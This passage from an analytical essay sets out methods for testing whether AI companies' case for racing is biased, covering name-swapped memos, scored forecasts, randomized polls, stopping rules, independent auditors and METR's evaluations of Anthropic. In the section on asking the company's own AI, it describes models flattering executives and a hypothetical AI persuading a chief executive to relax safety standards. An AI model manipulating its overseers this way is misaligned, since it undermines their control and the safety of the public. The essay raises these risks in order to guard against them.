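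A company can run the same-standard test as an experiment on its own staff by swapping the names in a memo. Suppose a memo argues that Anthropic should release a model before testing is complete because OpenAI is two months ahead. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, read it as written, and the other half read a version in which OpenAI wants to release early because Anthropic is ahead. If 60% of the first group approve Anthropic's release and 30% of the second group approve OpenAI's, the reviewers are favouring their own company. The company would need about 42 reviewers in each group to detect a difference that large four times out of five.

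Stark and Milyavsky describe related evidence that names affect judgment. Negotiators often think less of a settlement offer just because the other side made it. Because staff know their own company's safeguards better than a rival's, both versions of the memo should include the same description of safeguards. If reviewers still prefer their own company, they should have to name the fact that justifies the difference. The swap will not work if reviewers recognise the real case, so it is best used early or on a slightly altered case.

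### Forecasts and anonymous polls

A company can use forecasts to find out who was right. One common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the probability someone gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who was 90% sure that a rival would release a stronger model by June scores 0.81 if it didn't, and someone who was 60% sure scores 0.36. A company that scored hundreds of these forecasts could see whether its executives regularly overestimate their rivals' speed.

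A company can run an internal prediction market, where staff trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company in a 2015 paper. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with up to 25% lower squared error. But prices in Google's market were too high for outcomes that were good for Google, so employees can share a bias even when they bet on their beliefs. Stark and Milyavsky also note that offering participants in a mock trial €100 for an accurate prediction did not reduce their bias.

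People can manipulate a scoring system. Tetlock and Mellers describe how Heinz, the food company, paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers responded by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, which hurt the company as a whole. Forecasters can improve their scores by choosing easy questions, or by persuading the scorer that they were wrong only about the timing. Someone other than the forecasters should therefore choose the questions and judge the answers.

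Forecasts can change what happens. If a company predicts that a rival will overtake it and speeds up in response, the prediction may turn out wrong even though it was reasonable. Forecasts also can't directly measure the effect of the company's choice, because nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The company can still use forecasts to test the steps leading to that effect, such as how quickly rivals catch up and whether they copy a safety practice.

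A company should record the probability that a rival is moving fast separately from its decision about how to respond. Some executives will defend a wrong forecast by saying it was the safer mistake, since underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating one. That may be a good reason to prepare for a fast rival, but it doesn't make one more likely.

Anonymous polls can reveal doubts that staff don't raise in meetings. People on a small team may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a coin flip can protect them even from whoever runs the poll. Each person flips a coin privately, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails, so nobody can tell why any one person said yes. Suppose 500 employees respond to "Have we understated a risk in order to keep our schedule?" and 62% say yes. The coin accounts for about 50 points, and the other 12 come from the half who answered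 honestly, so about 24% of staff think the company has understated a risk, give or take eight or nine points.

Staff polls are weaker evidence about the mission itself, because most people who thought poorly of the company never joined. If 80% of Anthropic's staff thought the company made the world safer, that would be unsurprising whether or not they were right. A poll in which 60% thought it did not would be much more informative. Leaders can also bias a poll through its wording, so reviewers outside the leadership should write the questions and ask the same ones each quarter.

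### Stopping conditions and who may change them

People may not notice that they have missed a goal unless someone shows them what they originally wrote. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues called the lawyers after their cases ended, they didn't remind the lawyers of their goals. About 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their goals, but their original answers showed that 57% had. Two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the outcome. An executive who promised to stop "if things got dangerous" could likewise fail to do so without feeling that she had broken a promise.

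The template statement in *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* commits a company only to "strongly consider" stopping if it sees the warning signs it has listed. A company can consider stopping and then carry on, so the commitment would be stronger if the company had to stop unless particular people voted to continue. Each condition for stopping should also match a reason for racing. For example, a company that races because its rivals are reckless should say how those rivals would have to behave to count as careful enough.

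A strict condition for pausing can create pressure to deny that a model has met it, as Karnofsky found with Anthropic's original pause commitment. A company can reduce that pressure by having people who lose nothing from a pause judge the results. It can also make the response proportionate, so that an ambiguous result leads to a two-week delay and more tests instead of a choice between no delay and an indefinite one.

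Many large clinical trials separate these roles. The organisers write the rules for stopping in advance, and an independent committee sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. The drug company usually doesn't see those results while the trial is running, so it can't adjust the rules to suit them. An AI company can't be kept from seeing its own models' results, so it needs stricter rules about amendments. For example:

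1. Staff can tighten a condition at any time, with immediate effect.
2. Loosening a condition takes 90 days and doesn't apply to any model already in training.
3. Reviewers with no stake in the launch must approve the change by a two-thirds majority.
4. The company publishes the old text, the new text and the reviewers' objections.
5. In an emergency the leadership can override a condition, but the override expires after 30 days and the board has to hear the case against it.

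The 90-day wait would sometimes keep a bad rule in force, which can do harm, for instance by preventing a company from releasing a tool that would help defend against an attack. The emergency rule exists for such cases, but it would also be the easiest rule to abuse, because nearly every month in a race can look like an emergency.

### Saunders's principles

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning over its leadership and decisions. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, asks what could guide someone whose reasoning may be biased, misinformed or manipulated. He thinks it isn't enough to choose the action that seems to have the best consequences, since the corrupt reasoning would also affect that choice. He prefers rules that would limit the damage if the person following them turned out to be wrong. In brief, they are:

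1. Get the broadest legitimate authority you can for a dangerous decision, and include people with no conflict of interest.
2. Don't impose serious risks on others unless the evidence of a net benefit is overwhelming.
3. If you race, have a plan for leaving the race.
4. Keep checking how close the race really is.
5. Weigh the harm of an opponent's victory against the risks of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives, such as negotiation.
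7. Don't hand power to anyone who can't be held to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer follow your own principles.

The second principle is strict. Saunders says benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't justify a risk, but benefits ten times as large might. In the first calculation of a company's counterfactual effect, joining the frontier lowered the probability of catastrophe by 3.5 points in some ways and raised it by 2.4 in others. The benefit was about 1.5 times the harm, so Saunders's rule would forbid joining. That protects against an executive who has exaggerated the benefits. But if her estimates were right, obeying the rule would leave the probability of catastrophe 1.1 points higher. Saunders accepts this kind of loss because he fears mistaken action more than mistaken inaction when failure can't be undone. The rule is easier to defend for a company that might start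 a race than for one that could calm a race already under way.

On the third principle, Saunders says a company could keep its staff and have them make its existing models more reliable instead of making models more capable. On the fourth, he warns companies not to "race your own shadow", which means speeding up because of a rival they haven't checked on. A rival that is just behind because it copied the leader may also be unable to overtake.

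Saunders began forming the principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model rated "Critical", its most severe risk level. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. Saunders and several others argued against it, and OpenAI committed not to release models at the two highest risk levels unless it could reduce the risk. The chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Staff can therefore change a policy by objecting before it is final, but they may have no say in how leaders apply it.

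Saunders wrote down his principles before reading Anthropic's views on SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, so that he could see clearly where the two conflicted. Anyone at an AI company could likewise write down what would count as a responsible decision before learning what the leadership has decided.

### A worked audit: will the lead be spent on safety?

Of these methods, only prediction markets have a record of success in companies' ordinary business. Considering the opposite has worked in laboratories and with some experts, while listing weaknesses worked with students but failed with practising lawyers. The evidence on accountability comes mainly from laboratories and simulations. The reversal test, the swapped memo and Saunders's principles are supported by argument. Nobody has run a trial of whether written stopping conditions improve an AI company's decisions. A company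 that wants to audit its reasoning should therefore start with a forecast it can score, and use the other methods to improve that forecast.

In this invented example, a company says it must stay ahead because it will use its lead to work on safety. On January 11, 2027, it turns this claim into the following record.

| Question | What the company writes down | What would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
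| When does the promise apply? | On the day an internal model first completes half of 40 chosen AI research tasks without help | Staff learn of the result and don't report it within a week |
| How large is the lead? | Three months, measured by how long the nearest rival would need to match that result | The lead on that day is under two months |
| What share will be spent? | Two months: the next large training run starts on day 90 instead of day 30 | The run starts before day 90 |
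| What will it be spent on? | Half of research computing power goes to ten listed safety projects, up from 15% | The projects get less than half, or the model does capabilities research in the meantime |
| Who verifies it? | Two auditors on fixed pay, and embedded evaluators, with access to the computing logs | The company denies them the logs |
| When does the forecast end? | December 31, 2027 | No result by then counts as "untested", not as a promise kept |

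The company has to file its training schedule along with the record. Otherwise, a company that already planned to start the run on day 90 could describe the wait as a sacrifice. Listing the safety projects in advance prevents it from relabelling capabilities work as safety work later. The size of the lead is the hardest thing to verify because rivals hide their best models. The auditors should therefore give a range and say how much of the rival's progress seems to come from copying.

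Next, the executives estimate how likely the company is to keep the promise. Their first answer is 85%. The auditors then ask about each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

- The lead is at least two months on the day: 60%.
- Staff report the result within a week: 80%.
- The company delays the run by the full two months: 50%.
- The safety projects get their share of the computing power, and the model does no capabilities research: 70%.

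Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%. The executives probably arrived at 85% by thinking about their intentions, and forgot how many other things had to go right. But 17% may be too low, because people who estimate a chain of steps can be too pessimistic about each one, and because the company might do some good by delaying for only one month. The executives should have to reconcile the two figures in writing. Suppose they settle on 30%.

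The lower probability weakens the case for racing. Ignoring partial delays, a 30% chance of spending two months on caution at the end gives an average of 0.6 months. If racing shortens the time available for safety research by one month, each month of caution at the end has to be worth about 1.7 earlier months to make up for it. At the original 85%, it would have to be worth only about 0.6 earlier months. Amodei thinks that safety researchers learn much more from stronger models, so the company might still conclude that racing is worthwhile, but it would now know how much that conclusion depends on this belief.

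The auditors can also give half of the forecasters the same record under a rival's name. If staff give their own company a 30% chance of keeping the promise and a rival 5%, they should point to evidence in the two companies' records that explains the difference.

One forecast won't show much about the executives' judgment, so the company should also have them make smaller ones that resolve sooner, such as whether the safety projects will get their planned computing power in the first quarter. If executives make 20 independent forecasts at 80% confidence, about 16 should come true. If only ten do, the executives are almost certainly overconfident, because well-calibrated forecasters would get ten or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time.

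Now suppose the model passes its tests in August, the rival releases something stronger on day 40, and the company starts its training run on day 45. The claim that it would spend its lead on safety was false. Starting early may still have been right, since the lead had disappeared. But the company was relying on a lead that didn't last, so it should give the argument much less weight the next time it wants to race.

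### Asking the company's own AI

An executive can ask an AI model to do much of this work, including listing weaknesses, swapping names and estimating each step of a plan. A model will produce objections that nervous employees might keep to themselves. But language models tend to agree with the person asking, and the company also designed the training of its own model, so that model's agreement with the executive is much weaker evidence than an independent adviser's.

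A more serious possibility is that the model has aims of its own. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five hypothetical scenarios, including one in which an AI persuades a chief executive to relax safety standards. The eight experts surveyed for the paper disagreed about which scenarios were riskiest. Even without hidden aims, an AI adviser could do harm if rival companies relied on similar models. Suppose five chief executives each ask their model whether competitors will honour an agreement to slow down, and every model's answer is too pessimistic in the same way. All five companies might then race because of the same error.

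Models have one advantage over people as subjects of the name-swapping test. A person who has read one version of a memo can't judge the other independently, but a company can give each version to a model hundreds of times in separate sessions that share no memory. If the model recommends an early release for Anthropic more often than for OpenAI on the same facts, its advice is biased. Equal treatment wouldn't prove that the advice is good, because the model could be equally wrong about both companies or could recognise the test.

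When an executive is making a decision about safety rules, the company could have her write down her answer and how confident she is before she consults a model, and save the whole conversation. She should also ask another developer's model to argue the opposite case. If her view then moves towards faster development, human reviewers can read the conversation and check whether she learned a new fact or only heard a more persuasive version of what she already believed.

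## Checks that outsiders can run

A company that audits its own reasoning chooses the questions and can stop when the answers become awkward. Outsiders are more independent but see much less, and they can't observe motives. If an executive says her company must stay ahead to keep the world safe, no auditor can tell whether she would still say so if she owned no shares in it.

An auditor can check whether the facts a lab leader relies on are true, whether her forecasts came true, whether she judges rivals by the standard she applies to herself, and whether the company followed its own procedures. Bias and incompetence should both worsen a company's results on these checks over time, so poor results alone don't prove bias.

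### What makes auditors report honestly

Auditors have interests too, especially when the company they audit chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must hire auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 factories. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements and found that when factories hired their own auditors as usual, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

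The researchers randomly chose half of the factories for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
3. Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

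Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

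Gujarat already had rules for auditors that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows which mattered most. It is also better evidence about fraud than about self-deception. The usual price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

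Auditors can also favour a client without intending to. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found that people who valued a company on behalf of an interested party favoured that party in public. Their private estimates were biased the same way, even when they had a clear incentive to be accurate. Asking an auditor for an honest private opinion will therefore not remove the bias.

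Making auditors declare their conflicts may not help much either. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), participants guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly, using advice from someone who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. Participants who heard the disclosure discounted the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict.

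One explanation Cain and colleagues offered is moral licensing, meaning that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people. Their other explanation, that advisers exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, seems safer because moral licensing has replicated poorly. Disclosure can still help if advisers are able to avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that having to disclose conflicts led more advisers to turn them down.

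These results suggest that AI companies should not choose their auditors or pay them directly. For example, the largest developers could pay into a common fund, and a lottery could assign each of them a qualified auditor. A second team could then repeat some of the auditor's work.

Re-checks of AI audits need a different design from Gujarat's. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified one reading at each of ten factories had an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the second team re-checked whole reports, an AI auditor with one client and one report a year would face only a 20% chance of a re-check each year. The second team should instead re-check a random fifth of the findings in every report, such as the date a training run began or the score on a dangerous-capability test. Some findings will be judgments that can't be measured again, and for those the second team can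 only say whether it would have reached the same conclusion.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

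Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment for its first large assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money.

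Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, fits the criteria less well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI. A damaging report could end a valuable partnership and make Accenture's other customers nervous about AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report.

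METR's assessment is an example of what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. Its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anyone estimating how many months a company takes away from safety research needs figures like these, and outsiders could not have produced them without such access. But METR measured only Anthropic's speed, and the case for racing also depends on how rivals respond.

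Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would have this reason to redact whether it wanted the field to slow down or wanted to protect its lead. A second evaluator could read a random sample of the redacted passages and report how many would help a competitor.

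The number of redactions in a review depends partly on how much the evaluators saw, so it is a poor measure of openness. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The November assessment has far more redactions, partly because METR had seen far more. Readers should therefore check what the evaluators could see and who had final approval of the text. For METR's September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR (2026) approved the final version. METR also noted that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

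### What METR has criticised

The strongest evidence that METR can act independently is that it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic made a similar argument in its August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

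METR could also compare the public report with a private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

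The public wording was more confident than the private wording, in the direction that suited Anthropic. But the company also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it may have been giving its honest best guess. One estimate just below a round number is weak evidence of bias. The false readings in Gujarat were detectable because so many fell just below the limit. If a company's estimates kept falling just below the levels that would require it to act, outsiders would have good reason to suspect the estimates.

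Between the two risk reports, Anthropic also updated its threshold for AI that automates research. Whenever a company changes a threshold, an evaluator can apply the old and new versions to the same test results. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should explain why the old one was wrong.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

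METR's published disagreements weaken the charge that friendship has silenced it, but they do not address the complaint about its authority. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, much as the factories in Gujarat could replace an auditor they disliked. The law Amodei proposed in November would fix much of this problem if it also stopped companies from choosing their own evaluators.

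Shared beliefs may be harder to deal with than friendship. Many professional AI evaluators worry about the same catastrophes as Anthropic's staff. They should be good at noticing when a safety test is too easy, but may be slower to question the belief that a careful company needs to be at the frontier. An evaluation team could include someone who has no view on AI but knows how companies mislead themselves, such as an accident investigator.

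Evaluators can only verify claims that are precise enough to be shown wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks most company claims about losing control of AI are too vague for this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can also judge the evaluators. An evaluator friendly to the company would then find it harder to conceal bias by giving only a general verdict. Her proposal conflicts with Anthropic's redactions, and any solution will have to give up some secrecy to gain trust.

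### The auditors due under the White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They made the general commitment in September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, which came later. By the same December date, each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it must have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

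Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or agree on an audit scope that leaves out its largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but readers can easily check her criticism against the text of the Accord.

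These commitments include none of Gujarat's four changes. Each company hires its own auditor, and nobody has promised to repeat the auditor's tests or reward accuracy. In that respect the Accord resembles the system Duflo and colleagues found to be largely corrupted. But the results may be better, because AI companies and their auditors have more to lose from a public scandal than a small factory does. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, which would be an opportunity to add the missing changes.

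An audit under the Accord could establish whether a company has the controls it describes and whether they work. It would not cover the decision to race unless the scope included it. If it did, an auditor could, for example, compare the company's public reasons for a release with the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

### Share offerings and court records

Companies are more careful when a false statement can cost them money. Mowshowitz noted in October that Anthropic had filed a registration statement, which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Investors misled by an executive's essay would generally have to show that the executive knew it was misleading or was reckless about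 it.

A registration statement is a good source of facts about ownership, pay, spending and contracts. For example, an outsider can use it to estimate how much each executive gains if the share price rises. Contracts for computing power are especially relevant to a promise to stop. If a company must pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power even if it doesn't use it, stopping could bankrupt the company, and the registration statement should list that risk.

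The law constrains the central claim much less. "We believe that our work makes AI safer" is an opinion, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. A company that had privately estimated that its work made AI more dangerous would take a legal risk by publishing that sentence, but one that had never made an estimate might face less risk. This is another reason to ask companies for their estimates.

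Warnings in a company's registration statement are weak evidence of what its leaders fear. Lawyers list every danger they can think of, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. An executive who plays down a danger in an interview but lists it in the registration statement has not necessarily admitted anything. A contradiction between the interview and the statement about a fact, such as the share of computing power that goes to safety research, would be much more telling.

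Court cases can reveal what leaders wrote in private. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of abandoning its non-profit mission, made many early emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI did not exist yet, so Altman had no company to defend when he made this argument about a less careful rival. But he was writing to a potential backer who was known to distrust Google, so the email is only moderate evidence that he believed the argument.

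Another of the emails shows that even close colleagues can be unsure of each other's motives. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked with both Musk and Altman, wrote to them about the company's future. He worried that Musk would end up with absolute control over AGI, and he asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation.

Court records are also a biased sample. Each side presents the emails that help its case, Musk runs a competitor, and the suit is about OpenAI's structure more than its safety decisions. Executives who have seen their old emails used as evidence will probably write fewer candid ones. Outsiders can use these records to establish what a leader said on a particular date, but not how often leaders said such things.

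### Staff who talk to outsiders

Most of the checks above work better if employees can tell evaluators what they know. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with them. In a letter, all three said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

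Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, and their dismissal may still have frightened colleagues who had broken no rules. A company that works with outside evaluators needs rules about what staff may share, because a careless disclosure could help someone steal a model. But the company also has an interest in calling a disclosure careless if it is embarrassing.

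To apply the same-standard test, an independent investigator could ask how OpenAI had treated employees who shared equally sensitive information with a supplier or investor. If those employees received only a warning and the safety researchers lost their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. The investigator could also compare how many safety concerns staff raised before and after October 9. A fall would support the researchers' fear, although it could also occur because OpenAI had fixed its problems.

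SB 53, a California AI safety law that took effect in 2026, protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act on it. It does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports. Legislators could add evaluators whom a company has formally admitted, or companies could write that protection into their contracts. Either change would make it safer for employees to answer an evaluator's questions, without protecting someone who sent a model's weights to a journalist.

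### A protocol that needs only public documents

Outsiders with no access, such as a university group, can still test for bias by systematically comparing many statements.

**Collecting dated claims.** The group first chooses a period, a list of companies and the types of document to include, and publishes these rules before reading anything. Without fixed rules, it could find damning quotations from any company it disliked. The group then collects every statement about speed, safety or rivals from policies, essays, interviews, registration statements and court exhibits. It should use archived copies, because companies edit their web pages.

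**Extracting predictions.** Two people separately rewrite each claim as a prediction that could be proved false by a certain date. For example, Anthropic's promise of a risk report every three to six months is easy to test. The company has published reports for February and August 2026, so whether it kept the promise depends on the exact dates. Claims such as "we take safety seriously" go on a separate list of untestable claims. The length of that list also matters, because a company that makes only untestable claims can't be shown to be wrong.

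**Raters can score the claims without knowing which company made them.** An assistant first removes the names of companies, people and products. Raters then judge how well the evidence available at the time supported each claim, and whether each prediction came true. Some raters will recognise famous statements, so the group should ask raters to guess the company. With six companies, random guesses would be right about 17% of the time, so if raters are right 60% of the time, removing the names has not hidden the companies.

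The group also needs to check that raters agree more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa measures this as (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is how often two raters agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 80% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.6. That is usually good enough for this kind of judgment, but if kappa is close to zero, the scores are meaningless.

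**Comparing the scores with incentives at the time.** A separate team that has not seen the scores records what each company stood to gain when it made the claim. It notes whether the company was ahead or behind, raising money, or facing a new law. A claim that rivals are about to catch up helps a company that wants to release a model early, but hurts one that is trying to reassure investors about its lead. The team should therefore classify each claim by its date and context as well as its wording.

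Suppose 45 of 100 convenient predictions come true, compared with 65 of 100 inconvenient ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 or 14 points either way, so luck is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 predictions of each kind, the margin would be about 30 points, and the same difference could easily be luck. No company makes many testable predictions a year, so the first useful results will probably be about the industry as a whole.

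Convenient predictions might also fail more often because they are harder to get right. To check this, the group can ask independent forecasters to estimate each prediction's probability using only what was known at the time. If the forecasters gave both kinds the same chance of coming true, difficulty would not explain the gap in failure rates.

**The group should publish all the companies' results together.** A report on one company could lead readers to assume its rivals are better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent, since it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. The group should set the publication date in advance so that nobody can time the release to damage a share sale. Companies may correct factual errors but not change the scores. The group should also score the companies' leading critics by the same method and release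 its data so that others can repeat the work.

| Result | What it would support | What it would not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's convenient predictions fail more often than its inconvenient ones | Its interests affect its forecasts or what it chooses to say | Whether its leaders believed the predictions |
| All companies show the same gap | The problem is common to the industry | That any one company deserves more trust than its rivals |
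| There is no gap | Any bias in testable claims is too small to detect | That untestable claims, such as the effect of joining the race, are free of bias |
| A company condemns rivals for something it does itself | It applies uneven standards | That its own conduct is unsafe |
| A registration statement contradicts an essay on a fact | At least one of them is wrong | Whether the error was deliberate |
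| A company keeps its dated promises | Its promises are worth something | That the promises make anyone safer |

The Accord's deadlines would make a good first trial because six companies have made the same promises for the same dates. In February 2027, raters could read an anonymous description of what each company had done and judge whether the auditor was independent, the published timeline contained real dates, and the minimum standards existed. The board meeting would be harder to score, since a company that promised only to "aim" for one could fail to hold it without breaking the promise.
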